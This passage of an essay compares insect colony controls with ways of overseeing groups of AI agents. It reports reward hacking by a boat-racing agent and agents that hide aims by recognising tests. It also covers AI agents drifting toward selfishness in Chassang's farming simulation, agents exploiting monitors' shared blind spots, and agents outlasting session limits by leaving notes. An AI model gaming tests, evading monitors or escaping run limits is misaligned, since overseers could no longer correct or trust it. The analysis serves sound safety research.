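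Workers produce a much larger share of the males in *Bombus wilmattae*, a Central American species that also has annual colonies. Huth-Schwarz and colleagues tested 115 males from five colonies and estimated that 85 per cent were workers' sons. Between four and eight workers in each colony had produced these sons. In at least four of the colonies, the workers laid the eggs five weeks or more before the queen died, so her death does not explain why they reproduced. The dominant workers may have eaten the queen's eggs, or those of other workers, but nobody has observed their behaviour.

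## Which features of insects AI agents lack

Some writers have concluded from the success of insect colonies that people could control groups of AI agents by the same means. The argument has four steps:

1. Insect colonies contain capable members whose interests diverge.
2. Known mechanisms keep most of those members from defecting.
3. AI agents resemble insects in the ways that matter to those mechanisms.
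4. The mechanisms should therefore work on AI agents too.

The biology supports the claims about insects. Strassmann and Queller point out that kin selection theory predicted many of a colony's conflicts, including those over the sex ratio and over who becomes queen, yet defection is rare in many species. The resemblance between insects and AI agents is much more doubtful, but popular proposals tend to assume it. *Using inspiration from natures proven systems to apply to AI problems* (Johnson, 2025) models an AI system on honeybee policing. Five rival "queens" vote on every major action, a mandate signed by humans replaces the queen's pheromone, and "worker police" veto whatever breaks the mandate. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly uses carpenter ants' collective choice of a new nest as its model. Choosing collectively helps a group make good decisions but does not stop its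 members from defecting.

The table lists six features of insects on which colonies' controls depend.

| Feature of insects | Controls that need it | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| They defect mainly by breeding | Egg policing, sterility, control of caste | Can defect in many ways |
| Heredity fixes their interests | Restraint among relatives, workers' readiness to police | Get their aims from training and instructions |
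| Police are about as able as those they police | Policing by workers | Have equal police only if people provide them |
| Signals depend on the state of the body | Queen pheromones, fertility signals | Can send messages that do not reflect their aims |
| Bodies cannot be copied | Attacks on defectors, killing of surplus queens | Can run as many identical copies |
| Many colonies failed and left no descendants | All of them, since selection refined them | Learn from failures that people can detect and afford |

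### Defecting without breeding

Insects defect almost entirely by breeding, or by gaining a position from which they can breed, so a colony's controls have little else to prevent. A honeybee worker who defects lays an egg that policing workers can find and recognise, so they don't need to work out what she is doing. Sterility works for a similar reason. A *Pheidole* worker has no ovaries, but she doesn't need them to forage or fight, so the colony loses none of her labour.

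An AI agent can defect without producing anything as recognisable as an egg. It might report unfinished work as finished, use its access to a database for something other than its task, or exploit a flaw in how people score its work. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes an agent trained to get the highest score in a boat-racing game. The agent went round in a circle, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the course. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but scored higher than agents that followed the course.

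Most of the abilities an agent would use to defect are ones it needs for its work. For example, preventing an agent from changing files would stop it from sabotaging a program but also from repairing it. Withholding a permission therefore resembles sterility in worker insects only when the agent's task doesn't require that permission.

An AI agent's closest equivalent to breeding is making unauthorised copies of itself. Designers could imitate sterility quite closely by denying agents access to the files that define the model, but an agent could still defect in all the other ways.

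### Aims without heredity

What an insect stands to gain by helping or defecting depends on who her relatives are. Selection has shaped her behaviour accordingly, so she does not need to know who they are. An AI agent's aims come instead from its training, its instructions and whatever it reads while working, so similarity between models is a poor guide to whether their aims agree. Two runs of the same model can have opposing aims if one has to write a program and the other has to find fault with it, and two different models can work towards the same end.

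Kin selection has not shaped AI agents, and this matters most for identical copies. Natural selection does not favour a clonal raider ant that puts her own daughters ahead of a clone's, because the daughters carry the same genes. Nothing comparable makes one copy of an AI model value another's success. Training might produce copies that do, but if their shared aim were wrong, they would cooperate in pursuing it.

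Designers can still borrow Hamilton's rule as a formula. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replaces reproduction with safety, so that an agent may accept extra risk to protect a neighbour that is more critical to the system. The rule may be useful to program into agents, but it doesn't predict how they would behave without it. In insects, it describes behaviour that natural selection favours whether or not anyone intends it.

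Hendrycks argues that selection will shape AI agents too. Selection needs only variation, some way for traits to persist, and differences in how well the variants spread. Companies already use varied models and copy the ones that work best. If competition forces them to keep whichever agents are most effective, he expects that agents that deceive people and seek power will spread in place of more scrupulous ones.

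Kinship would not protect people from such agents. AI agents would be far more similar to each other than to humans, so any tendency to favour kin would lead them to favour other AI agents. In Hamilton's rule, the relatedness r between a human and an AI agent is close to zero, so rB is too, and selection would not favour helping humans when doing so reduces the agent's own fitness. Hendrycks remarks that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AI agents, and that we would not want AI agents to treat us as we treat cows.

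The point about kinship is convincing. Selection among AI agents is less certain to resemble selection in the wild, because people decide which models to train, copy and withdraw, more as they do when breeding livestock. Hendrycks replies that competition leaves people little choice, since a company that keeps a safer but less effective agent may lose to one that does not. His argument is therefore weaker the more companies and governments can limit that competition.

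Even agents with the same aim can work against it. Hendrycks points out that when an agent divides a goal among subagents, the parts may not add up to the original goal, and the subagents may have goals of their own. He compares them to company departments that make the rest of the firm dependent on them. Agents can also produce results that none of them intends, as when many people's reasonable decisions together cause a recession.

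### Police with nothing at stake

Honeybee workers police each other on roughly equal terms. A worker that eats another worker's egg has the same kind of body and senses as the one that laid it, and no bee could overpower thousands of others. AI agents are equally matched only if people make them so. People might assign a weak model to monitor a strong one, or a strong model might improve until its monitors can no longer understand its work.

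Hendrycks suggests that AI agents, with human help, could form a coalition to restrain any agent that seeks too much power. He calls this coalition an "AI Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state that keeps the peace among its subjects. He acknowledges that the coalition would be useless if one agent were stronger than all the others combined. He also warns that power often becomes highly concentrated, and that agents that can cooperate against a dangerous agent could also cooperate against humans.

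Insect police also gain from policing, since a honeybee worker that eats another worker's egg helps pass on her own genes. An AI agent does not gain in this way from catching another agent, so people have to train or instruct it to do so. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) therefore proposes that detecting bad behaviour and explaining to others why it is bad should be aims of alignment. But a monitor whose motives come from training can go wrong in the same ways as the agents it watches.

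### Signals that anyone can send

Insects that police their nestmates rely on signals that are hard to fake. The common wasp's fertility odour, for example, depends on the same hormone as fertility itself. An AI agent's account of its aims is only text, and a defecting agent can write "I followed the instructions" as easily as an honest one.

Johnson's signed mandate does not solve this problem. A cryptographic signature can prove that a human approved an instruction, but it doesn't reveal whether the agent carrying it out has some other aim. Johnson's verifiers are meant to compare each proposed action with the mandate. They could block an openly forbidden action, but would have more difficulty with a series of permitted actions that together do harm.

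Measurements of what happens inside a model would be closer to a fertility signal, because they would not depend on what the agent chose to report. Hendrycks supports developing such methods but cautions that models may be too complex for people to understand and that an agent may be honestly mistaken. If an agent believed that a dangerous plan was safe, even a perfect honesty test would not expose the danger.

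### Copies that accept deletion

Ants that kill a nestmate are rid of it, but when people stop one run of an AI agent, the model behind it remains, and thousands of other runs may have the same fault. The closest insect parallel is a single line of Cape honeybee workers that spread through other bees' colonies, whose defences failed to stop it. Sharing one model across runs also has an advantage, since a correction to the stored model reaches every later run.

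Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copying emulations could make cooperation much easier. An emulation is a computer program that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Its owner could save it when it was rested and concentrating well, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

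Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of copies that care more about their shared aims than about their own survival. These copies would accept deletion, whereas a copy that cared mainly about its own survival would want to escape it. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep those that learned best as the starting point for the next round and delete the rest.

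The same methods could produce copies that others could trust. Before using a saved state, its owners could run copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and examine the software directly. They would delete each working copy before experience could change its values. Shulman imagined rival governments using such copies to enforce a treaty. Each side would contribute copies to a joint inspection team, and every member could alert the outside world to a violation. Messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them.

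Shulman expected competition to favour these groups. If people could copy workers freely, wages would fall to the cost of running a copy, and a small advantage in productivity would let one line of copies outbid all the others for computers. Their members' willingness to die could also make the groups dangerous. In one of his examples, a country could destroy its enemy by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Individuals who cared about their own lives would find this terrible, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies.

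The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that, in both species and human organisations, small groups agree on values much more closely than large ones do. The parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, so their values drift apart, and finding and correcting the differences may take a lot of resources. Even perfect agreement on values does not guarantee good coordination.

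Hanson also thought that constantly returning to one saved state would slow innovation. If one copy learns to write contracts and another learns to design bridges, it may be impossible to merge what they have learned. The owners would have to give up some of that learning or use a single copy that is fairly good at everything but worse at each job than a specialist. He thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. An emulation could agree, before it was created, to a life that would end when it no longer earned enough to cover its costs.

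Hanson's objection about drifting values is weaker for AI agents whose models stay fixed while they work, because any number of runs can start from the same model. It is stronger if agents keep long memories or developers train them further for different jobs. His alternative also needs somebody to enforce the contracts. Shulman had argued that superorganisms would have an advantage where the law could not do this, as with unauthorised copying. Hanson answered that emulations would need enforceable property rights anyway, to protect them from other lines of copies, so extending those rights to copies of the same emulation would add little cost.

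The two disagreed more about how large cooperating groups would be than about whether they would form. Hanson accepted that many copies of one intensively trained emulation might do a range of jobs, and that they would coordinate somewhat better as a result.

Members of a group can be selfless towards each other and ruthless towards outsiders, as in many insect colonies. Shulman's prediction of self-sacrifice therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness.

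### Controls refined by failure

AI agents also lack the history of selection that refined a colony's controls. Over millions of years, colonies with worse controls left fewer descendants. In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2026) worked out when this process allows biologists to treat a whole colony as a single agent that maximises its own reproduction.

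Their model contains many colonies, each with one queen and a fixed number of workers that never breed. To see how it works, take a gene that some queens carry and assume, for simplicity, that each daughter queen inherits her mother's version. Let p be 1 for a colony whose queen carries the gene and 0 for any other colony, and let w be the colony's reproductive success relative to the average. The change in the share of queens that carry the gene is then

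change in average p = Cov(w, p)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far the two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose that half of the queens carry the gene, and that their colonies leave an average of 1.2 daughter colonies, against 0.8 for the rest. The covariance is 0.1, so in the next generation the share of carriers rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Only differences between colonies matter, because nobody except the queen can breed.

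Twyman and Gardner then examined six mathematical links between this equation and the idea of a colony as a maximising agent. One is that no rare mutation can spread if every colony is already doing as well as possible. Another is that some mutation can spread if all colonies fall equally short. All six links held, whether the colony's features depended on the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both. If the features depended on the workers' genes, the queen had to be at least very slightly related to the workers, since otherwise she could not pass on the genes that made the workers useful.

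The result changes if workers can also breed. Selection then acts within colonies as well, and the equation gains a second term:

change in average p = Cov(w, p) between colonies + average Cov(w, p) within colonies

Suppose a gene makes workers lay eggs. It makes colonies less productive, which lowers the gene's frequency by 2 percentage points in a generation, but its carriers have more young than their nestmates, which raises it by 5. The gene becomes 3 percentage points more common even though it harms the colonies that contain it. Considering only what is good for the colony would lead us to predict that the gene becomes rarer, which is wrong, and all six links fail.

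Few insects fully meet the model's conditions. Twyman and Gardner write that a single queen completely monopolises reproduction only in some stingless bees and some ants. The theory they extended, by Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, is a little more generous. In that theory, all six links hold for groups of clones and four of them hold for groups whose members differ genetically but cannot compete at all. Gardner and Grafen think that honeybee policing represses competition so thoroughly that biologists can explain most features of a hive by what is good for the hive. (*Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* re-examines their conditions and argues that there are two ways to understand the links, with different implications.)

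Gardner and Grafen do not think policing evolved for the good of the hive, because a colony could evolve as a unit only after policing had helped bring conflict under control. A worker polices to help spread her relatives' genes, which may not be best for the colony. A designer who gives agents the job of policing but no reason to do it well has left out the incentive that is part of the insect mechanism.

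Teams of AI agents do not evolve in this way. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* explains that selection between groups is most effective when the groups are small, their members are closely related, few individuals move between them, and no survivor of a failed group breeds in a new one. AI developers, by contrast, usually use the same model in many teams at once, and when one team fails, the model keeps working in the others.

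Training gives AI agents many failures to learn from, far more quickly than evolution could, but it can correct only the failures that people or their tests detect. The boat-racing agent, for example, succeeded by the measure its designers had chosen. Evolution weeds out failures even if nobody notices them, because a colony that dies leaves no descendants. It could also continue through the loss of any number of colonies, whereas people cannot tolerate many failures by agents that run a bank or a power grid.

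### The beekeeper's problem

Even if engineers overcame all these differences and built a group of AI agents that policed itself as well as a hive does, the people in charge might not get what they wanted, because a colony's controls serve the colony. Workers protect the queen's sons because those sons are their brothers. AI agents are not related to the humans who direct them, and their success does not depend on those humans' success as workers' success depends on the queen's. People who use AI agents are more like a beekeeper than a queen, because a beekeeper wants something from the hive that the bees did not evolve to provide.

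In a talk reported by UC Agriculture and Natural Resources, Thomas Seeley said that everything unmanaged colonies do "is done to favor their survival and their reproduction". Beekeepers often want something else. Seeley's *Darwinian beekeeping* lists 20 differences between the lives of wild and managed colonies, many of which benefit the keeper but harm the bees. Large hives, for example, hold more honey but make colonies less likely to swarm, which is how colonies reproduce. Bees also use about ten pounds of honey to replace each pound of wax a beekeeper removes.

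Good policing does not settle these conflicts in the beekeeper's favour. It keeps workers from laying eggs, which gives them more time to collect nectar but also to defend the nest, so the beekeeper might well find it harder to take honey from a better-policed colony.

Agents that police one another would likewise enforce whatever aim the group had. If the group misunderstood its instructions, its police might stop an agent that understood them correctly. An outsider who could imitate the right signals might turn the police against the people they were meant to protect, as parasitic *Lasius* queens make ants kill their own mother.

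Colony controls still have some use to people despite this objection. A company gets little from agents that sabotage each other, just as a beekeeper gets little honey from a hive full of laying workers. But besides preventing defection within the group, people have to make sure that the group's aim is the one they intended. Colonies offer no help with that because nobody assigned them an aim.

### What designers can do that beekeepers cannot

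Designers have much more control over AI agents than beekeepers have over bees. A beekeeper can open a hive, breed from chosen colonies, replace a queen or kill a troublesome colony, but cannot examine a bee's motives, restore a colony to its condition last month, or test a thousand identical copies of it under the same conditions. Designers can do something like all three with an AI agent, and they can retrain it afterwards.

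If an agent deletes the records of its own work, its designers can restore it to a state saved an hour earlier and rerun that hour many times, changing one detail each time, until they find what leads it to delete the records. They can then train the model differently, repeat the test and replace every copy in use. A colony cannot rehearse a defection before it happens, so its workers can only respond to eggs and insects that are already there.

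Designers could also reward cooperation directly. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that animal breeders and organisations can select whole groups instead of individuals, which makes each member's success depend on that of the others. AI designers could likewise compare whole teams of agents and train the next generation only from the best team. They would have to judge the teams by how well they do what people want, since otherwise they would only produce teams that cooperate well towards some other end.

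These powers largely answer the beekeeper objection, because they let people shape what agents aim for as well as how they treat each other. But each has limits. For example, returning an agent to a saved state removes only the changes made after it was saved, so if the saved state is already faulty, every copy made from it will be faulty too.

Selecting for one trait can also affect others. *Darwinian beekeeping* notes that beekeepers get rid of highly defensive colonies, which are also the most vigorous. Similarly, designers who remove every agent that questions an instruction might lose the agents that are best at noticing bad instructions.

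More seriously, tests may favour agents that behave well only during testing. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests and let them pollute more on the road. If 100 of 1,000 candidate agents have a hidden aim, 90 might reveal it during testing while the other ten recognise the test and behave well. After the designers discard the 90, the share of agents with a hidden aim falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but repeating the same test would not remove the remaining ten.

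Direct inspection might find some of them, because it does not depend on how an agent chooses to behave. Hendrycks thinks no single method is reliable enough, so designers should combine several with different weaknesses. Shulman advised people to select, test and cultivate the earliest emulations carefully, before groups of them became powerful enough to determine which values lasted.

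## Policing among AI agents

A company that runs thousands of AI agents cannot have people check every step, so it would help if the agents policed one another, as honeybee workers do. In *Interactive Alignment*, the economist Sylvain Chassang examines whether they could. He imagines a distant future in which AI agents do all the productive work and people control only the principles the agents start with. The agents can discipline each other only by refusing to trade. In his simulation, these refusals slowed the agents' drift towards selfishness but did not stop it.

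### The farming game

Chassang's agents manage farms. Half of the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and beer needs both. Each round has three stages:

1. Each farm chooses which of two kinds of seed to plant.
2. The game pairs each barley farm with a hops farm. They make beer if both agree to trade, and get nothing if either refuses.
3. Each farm decides how much of its beer to send to humans and invests the rest in expansion.

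Some farms then die, and the others compete for the vacant places. A farm's chance of winning a place is proportional to its investment, and the new farm inherits the winner's principles. A farm that sends half of its beer to humans therefore spreads half as fast as one that sends none, so the selfish farms take over unless something restrains them.

Each farm can see its partner's principles before it trades. Generous farms can hold selfish ones back by refusing to trade with them, because a farm that nobody will trade with has no beer to invest.

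### Rules that nobody enforces

Suppose every farm shares its beer and refuses to trade with farms that do not. A farm that stops sharing loses its partners. But a farm that keeps sharing and stops refusing selfish farms loses nothing, because the others have no rule against trading with it. It may even gain, since it can now trade with selfish farms. Such farms can become common enough that selfish farms find the partners they need to spread.

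A second rule could require farms to refuse anyone who trades with selfish farms, but nobody would enforce it. A third rule could protect the second but would itself go unenforced. Chassang proves that no finite number of such rules is stable, because farms can always drop the last rule without losing anything, which leaves the one before it unenforced. But a population of selfish farms is stable. A newcomer that shared its beer would have less to invest, and one that refused selfish partners would have almost nobody to trade with.

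A recursive rule avoids the problem. A farm that follows it refuses to trade with any farm that does not share, and also with any farm that lacks this same rule. If nearly every farm follows the rule, a farm that drops any part of it finds hardly any trading partners and dies out.

### How the recursive rule fails

The recursive rule works only while enough farms follow it. Let u be the share of farms that are selfish, and let s be the share of beer that rule-followers send to humans. A rule-follower trades only with other rule-followers, so it finds a willing partner with probability 1 − u and invests 1 − s of the beer. On average it invests

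(1 − s)(1 − u)

A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms but invests everything, so on average it invests u. Selfish farms therefore spread faster when

u > (1 − s)/(2 − s)

If rule-followers give away half of their beer, selfish farms can take over once they make up a third of the population, whereas rule-followers need two-thirds to win it back.

A single mutation rarely spreads to every farm, but if mutations keep happening, one eventually will. In a population of N farms, one selfish newcomer takes over from rule-followers with probability 1/(2 − s)^(N − 1). One rule-follower takes over from selfish farms with probability ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N − 1). With ten farms and s at one-half, these probabilities are 1 in 38 and 1 in 19,683. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, all the farms will be selfish more than 99 per cent of the time. Chassang thinks even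 this is optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

The calculation shows which side eventually wins, but that can take a very long time. With 100 farms, fewer than one selfish newcomer in 100 quadrillion would take over, so rare mutations would pose no practical danger. The rule is much more vulnerable if many farms change at once, as they did in Chassang's simulation.

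### A rule that adapts

Chassang's "pragmatic" farms share their beer and refuse to trade with other kinds of farm only when pragmatic farms are common enough. When they are a minority, they trade with everyone and keep all their beer, as selfish farms do. As their numbers grow, they first stop trading with other kinds of farm, then begin to share a little beer, and later share more. If they eventually give away half of their beer, they must make up at least two-thirds of the population before they share any.

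With these thresholds, pragmatic farms always spread at least as fast as selfish ones. Chassang proves that, if mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, a population of these two types consists entirely of pragmatic farms at least half of the time.

Half the time is a modest guarantee. The rule also survives partly by depriving humans. Pragmatic farms send them nothing when selfish farms are common, which is when humans have the fewest other suppliers.

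### What happened in the simulation

An OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm had a written list of principles, and all the farms in a run began with the same list. Chassang tested four lists, with ten runs for each:

- Altruists return at least half of their beer to humans and trade with anyone.
- Enforcers also refuse partners who do not commit to returning at least 40 per cent.
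- Norm enforcers follow the recursive rule, so they also refuse partners who are not selective about their own partners.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers apply all these restrictions only if farms as a whole returned more than 40 per cent of their beer in the last round. Otherwise, they accept any partner who returns something. They return half of their own beer if their partner commits to sharing and 30 per cent if not.

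The farms changed quickly. Forty of them died each round, and each farm had a one-in-four chance of having the model rewrite one of its principles based only on the last round's events. Every farm then revised its whole list of principles. The list was the farm's only memory and could hold only ten principles of up to 50 words each, so promises to humans took up space that the farm could have used for notes about which seeds grew best.

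| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Every list began with a promise of half the beer, at least to partners who shared, but even under the best list farms sent only a third. The share declined over time under all four lists, averaging about 6 per cent for the first three in the last 20 rounds. Pragmatic farms sent a larger share than the others throughout. Promises to humans usually weakened, became conditional or gave way to advice about growth and seeds, rather than disappearing all at once. Farms kept refusing trades after the sharing that refusals were supposed to protect had faded, so they went on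 losing beer when humans no longer gained much from the refusals.

Norm enforcers produced 23 per cent less beer than altruists because nearly a quarter of their trades failed. Compared with ordinary enforcers, they produced about 2,750 fewer units of beer and sent humans only 60 more, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Pragmatic farms lost almost as much production but sent humans about a quarter more beer than either group of enforcers, though this result was on the edge of statistical significance.

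The four lists ranked in the same order when each was run ten times with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Chassang also ran two versions of the simulation once each with GPT-5 mini. Pragmatic farms did best in both, but norm enforcers did worse than ordinary enforcers in one. The pragmatic rule's advantage therefore looks fairly reliable, but the recursive rule may be no better for humans than the simple one.

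### Who pays for the policing

Honeybee workers police each other by eating each other's eggs. They gain from doing so, so nobody has to punish workers that fail to police. Chassang's farms do need rules about enforcing rules, because a farm that refuses a trade to enforce a rule loses its own beer for that round and does better if other farms do the refusing.

The farms don't gain as a group either. Chassang contrasts his game with a theory that people came to punish cheats at their own expense because groups that punished cooperated better and so outcompeted other groups. In the game, a population of farms that all send half of their beer to humans would grow more slowly than a population of selfish farms, because humans contribute nothing that helps a farm expand. Competition between groups would therefore make matters worse. If people still controlled the electricity or the computers,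 they could give more of them to agents that police well, but in the game they don't.

Refusing to trade also works only if agents need each other. A farm that could grow both barley and hops would not be harmed by refusals, and Chassang accepts that this kind of policing would fail if a few large, integrated producers took over. Refusing also achieves little if agents do not alert humans. Chassang quotes an AI agent that declined to join other agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 because it was "clearly unethical", but the agents did not alert humans.

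### Do language models punish defectors?

Chassang's farms refuse trades because their principles require it. Other researchers have let language models choose whether to punish, often in a public goods game. Each player gets some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. Each player earns most by contributing nothing, even though the group as a whole would earn most if everyone contributed everything.

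In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent could join a group whose members could reward and punish each other or one whose members could not. Punishing cost one token and took three from the agent punished. In an earlier experiment, people punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, whereas every AI model rewarded more often than it punished.

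The four models without step-by-step reasoning contributed an average of 13.7 to 18.7 of their 20 tokens, compared with 18.3 for people. Three of the four hardly punished, so punishment explains little of their cooperation, although the threat of it might have helped. The reasoning models contributed an average of only 5.4 to 12.6 tokens. One of them, OpenAI's o1-mini, contributed five tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time. Two of the reasoning models had only one run each, and all the models are now old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

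The option to punish can reduce cooperation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of another old model, Qwen 2.5, in groups of four. The option lowered contributions in the final round at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens out of 20, whereas among people it raises them by about 12. Some sizes punished the players who contributed most, though this also depended on the wording of the instructions. The program counted answers it could not read as zero punishment.

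Agents do not seem to come up with costly punishment when they choose rules for their group. In 30 runs of *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed which rules to adopt and never proposed that members pay to punish each other. One group wrote a rule that would adjust contributions automatically, but the simulation did not carry it out, so each agent decided whether to comply. An evolutionary search for rules, by contrast, produced a rule to punish anyone who had contributed fewer than ten tokens.

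In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents instructed to punish defectors, and in some cases also agents that failed to punish defectors, reliably picked the right targets. But when the model could choose the size of the penalty, defectors took over by the second iteration, apparently because it set penalties too low. Larger fixed penalties led agents to switch to cooperative strategies.

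Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared punishment with other ways of keeping order. Eighteen agents, instructed to care only about their own gain, traded goods for 200 rounds. The researchers added programmed cheats in three waves, until cheats made up nearly half the market, and measured how much the other agents gained.

The score was 1,209 with communication alone. It fell to 685, the worst of the eight arrangements, when agents could pay to punish each other, and rose to 1,352 when they could see each other's reputations and cut links with cheats. The best arrangement scored 1,556 and let two traders hand their exchange to a neutral program so that neither could cheat. Preventing defection worked better than punishing it. Similarly, honeybees do better by underfeeding larvae than *Melipona* bees do by killing surplus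 queens.

Ng and Shen blame the failure of punishment on agents who left it to others. That cannot be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished, the market with punishment should have done about as well as the one with communication alone, but it did far worse even in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived (189 against 318). Perhaps the agents wasted resources punishing each other. Each arrangement had only one run, so the exact ranking may partly reflect luck. But *CoopEval* (2026), which tested six families of models in four simpler games, also found that a neutral mediator was one of the two most effective arrangements. The other was a binding contract, which did worse than communication alone in Ng and Shen's market.

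In Chassang's game, a cheat takes its trading partner's goods, so an agent that refuses to trade with cheats protects itself. An agent gains no such protection by cutting links to a selfish farm, because the farm is still a good trading partner and its selfishness harms only humans. AI agents may therefore police offences against each other much more readily than offences against people.

### Reading another agent's principles

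Chassang's farms can judge a partner because they can read its principles, much as ants can smell fertility. In his main text each farm sees its partner's full list, while an appendix describes a summary prepared by the simulation, but the information is true either way. If a farm could instead display the norm enforcers' list while keeping all its beer, it could trade with every norm enforcer and would spread twice as fast as they did. Such farms would grow from 1 per cent of the population to a majority in seven generations.

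Even slight uncertainty about how a machine works may be dangerous. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and copies of themselves. An efficient machine makes one copy, to replace itself, then makes goods for people. A rogue machine makes slightly more than one. Firms buy the machines and decide how much electricity each gets. If buyers can see exactly how a machine works, prices can keep rogue machines from spreading. Rogue machines sell for less, so firms gain little by making them and give them less electricity, and they die out.

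If buyers have only an imperfect measure of how many copies a machine makes, rogues can spread. Suppose the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with large errors steadily rarer than small ones. Buyers can then be sure that a machine is rogue only if the reading is above 1.1. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives such a reading 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if buyers destroy all its copies whenever this happens, it leaves an average of

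1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005

copies, so it slowly becomes more common. Smaller deviations bring a smaller advantage, but the chance of detection shrinks faster still. Ely and Szentes prove that, however accurate the measurement is, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make nothing but machines and people have nothing to consume.

This result depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the same machine would be detected 5 per cent of the time and leave only 0.96 copies, so destroying the copies would be enough to contain it. Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading. If they could combine readings from a whole line of machines, they might notice that the line's average was too high.

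An identity credential would help people keep such a record. It could prove which company runs an agent and which model the agent uses, and it could stop an agent with a bad record from returning under a new name. But it doesn't show what the agent intends, so it would remain valid if a misleading instruction gave the agent a new aim halfway through its task.

Publishing an agent's principles does not solve this either. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its model Claude, but that it is harder to check whether an agent applies its constitution to every important decision. A thorough check might also reveal a company's trade secrets. He suggests that agents could instead judge each other by their choices in context.

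An agent's choices are easier to observe than its principles, but they can still mislead. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that experiments on social norms among AI agents should also measure what the agents expect. One agent might contribute to a shared pot because it expects the others to contribute, and another because it believes the others think it should. The two behave alike while the others contribute, but if the others stop, the first may stop too.

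The most damaging attack on Ng and Shen's mediated market relied on other agents being able to verify a trader's actions but not its intentions. Hostile agents cited a real trade, then claimed that one of the traders was secretly saving its best offers for someone else. Combined with a flood of bait offers, these claims reduced the honest agents' gains by 13 per cent.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

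If three monitors each miss one bad action in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one bad action in a thousand will get past all three. If they always miss the same actions, the second and third monitors add nothing. Honeybee colonies have this weakness when Cape honeybees invade, because tens of thousands of host workers all fail to remove the invaders' eggs.

AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer, had the same underlying design, or were more accurate. More accurate monitors may therefore make fewer mistakes but have more of those mistakes in common.

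Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI models that acted as judges of other systems' work. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical errors. The ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same figure. If n judges have an average correlation of c, they are worth

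n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With c at 0.21, increasing the number of judges from 10 to 100 raises their worth only from 3.5 to 4.6, and no number of them would be worth more than 4.8. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

Using different kinds of monitor may help less than hoped. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that the two types made many of the same mistakes, even when the researchers used the vendors' more advanced models. The experiments tested grading of written work, so the results may differ for monitors that look for sabotage. Deliberate defection could make the problem worse, because an agent that found one monitor's blind spot could exploit it in every copy of that monitor.

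Chassang suggests keeping some highly capable models in reserve for monitoring, as doctors reserve certain antibiotics for infections that resist the others. Defecting agents would have had no chance to learn the reserve models' weaknesses, though models with similar training might still share blind spots. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. People could test monitors in a similar way, by planting known kinds of defection and seeing which ones every monitor misses.

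## Short runs, copying and inheritance among AI agents

Monitors will miss some defections, so it matters how much an AI agent can do before anyone stops it. Limiting how long an agent runs and how much it remembers is comparable to an insect worker's short life, and limiting its influence over later models is comparable to the worker's sterility. Limits on runs proved weak in July 2026, when OpenAI agents kept a joint project going for days by leaving each other notes.

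### What a short run prevents

An agent that keeps no memory between runs starts each run afresh from the same model. If it runs for two hours, it cannot carry out a week-long plan unless another agent continues the plan. If a misleading web page gives it a new aim halfway through a run, it loses that aim when the run ends. Designers can also test the exact state in which each run will start, as with Shulman's emulations.

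Short runs do nothing about faults in the model itself, or about harm that takes minutes, such as deleting a database.

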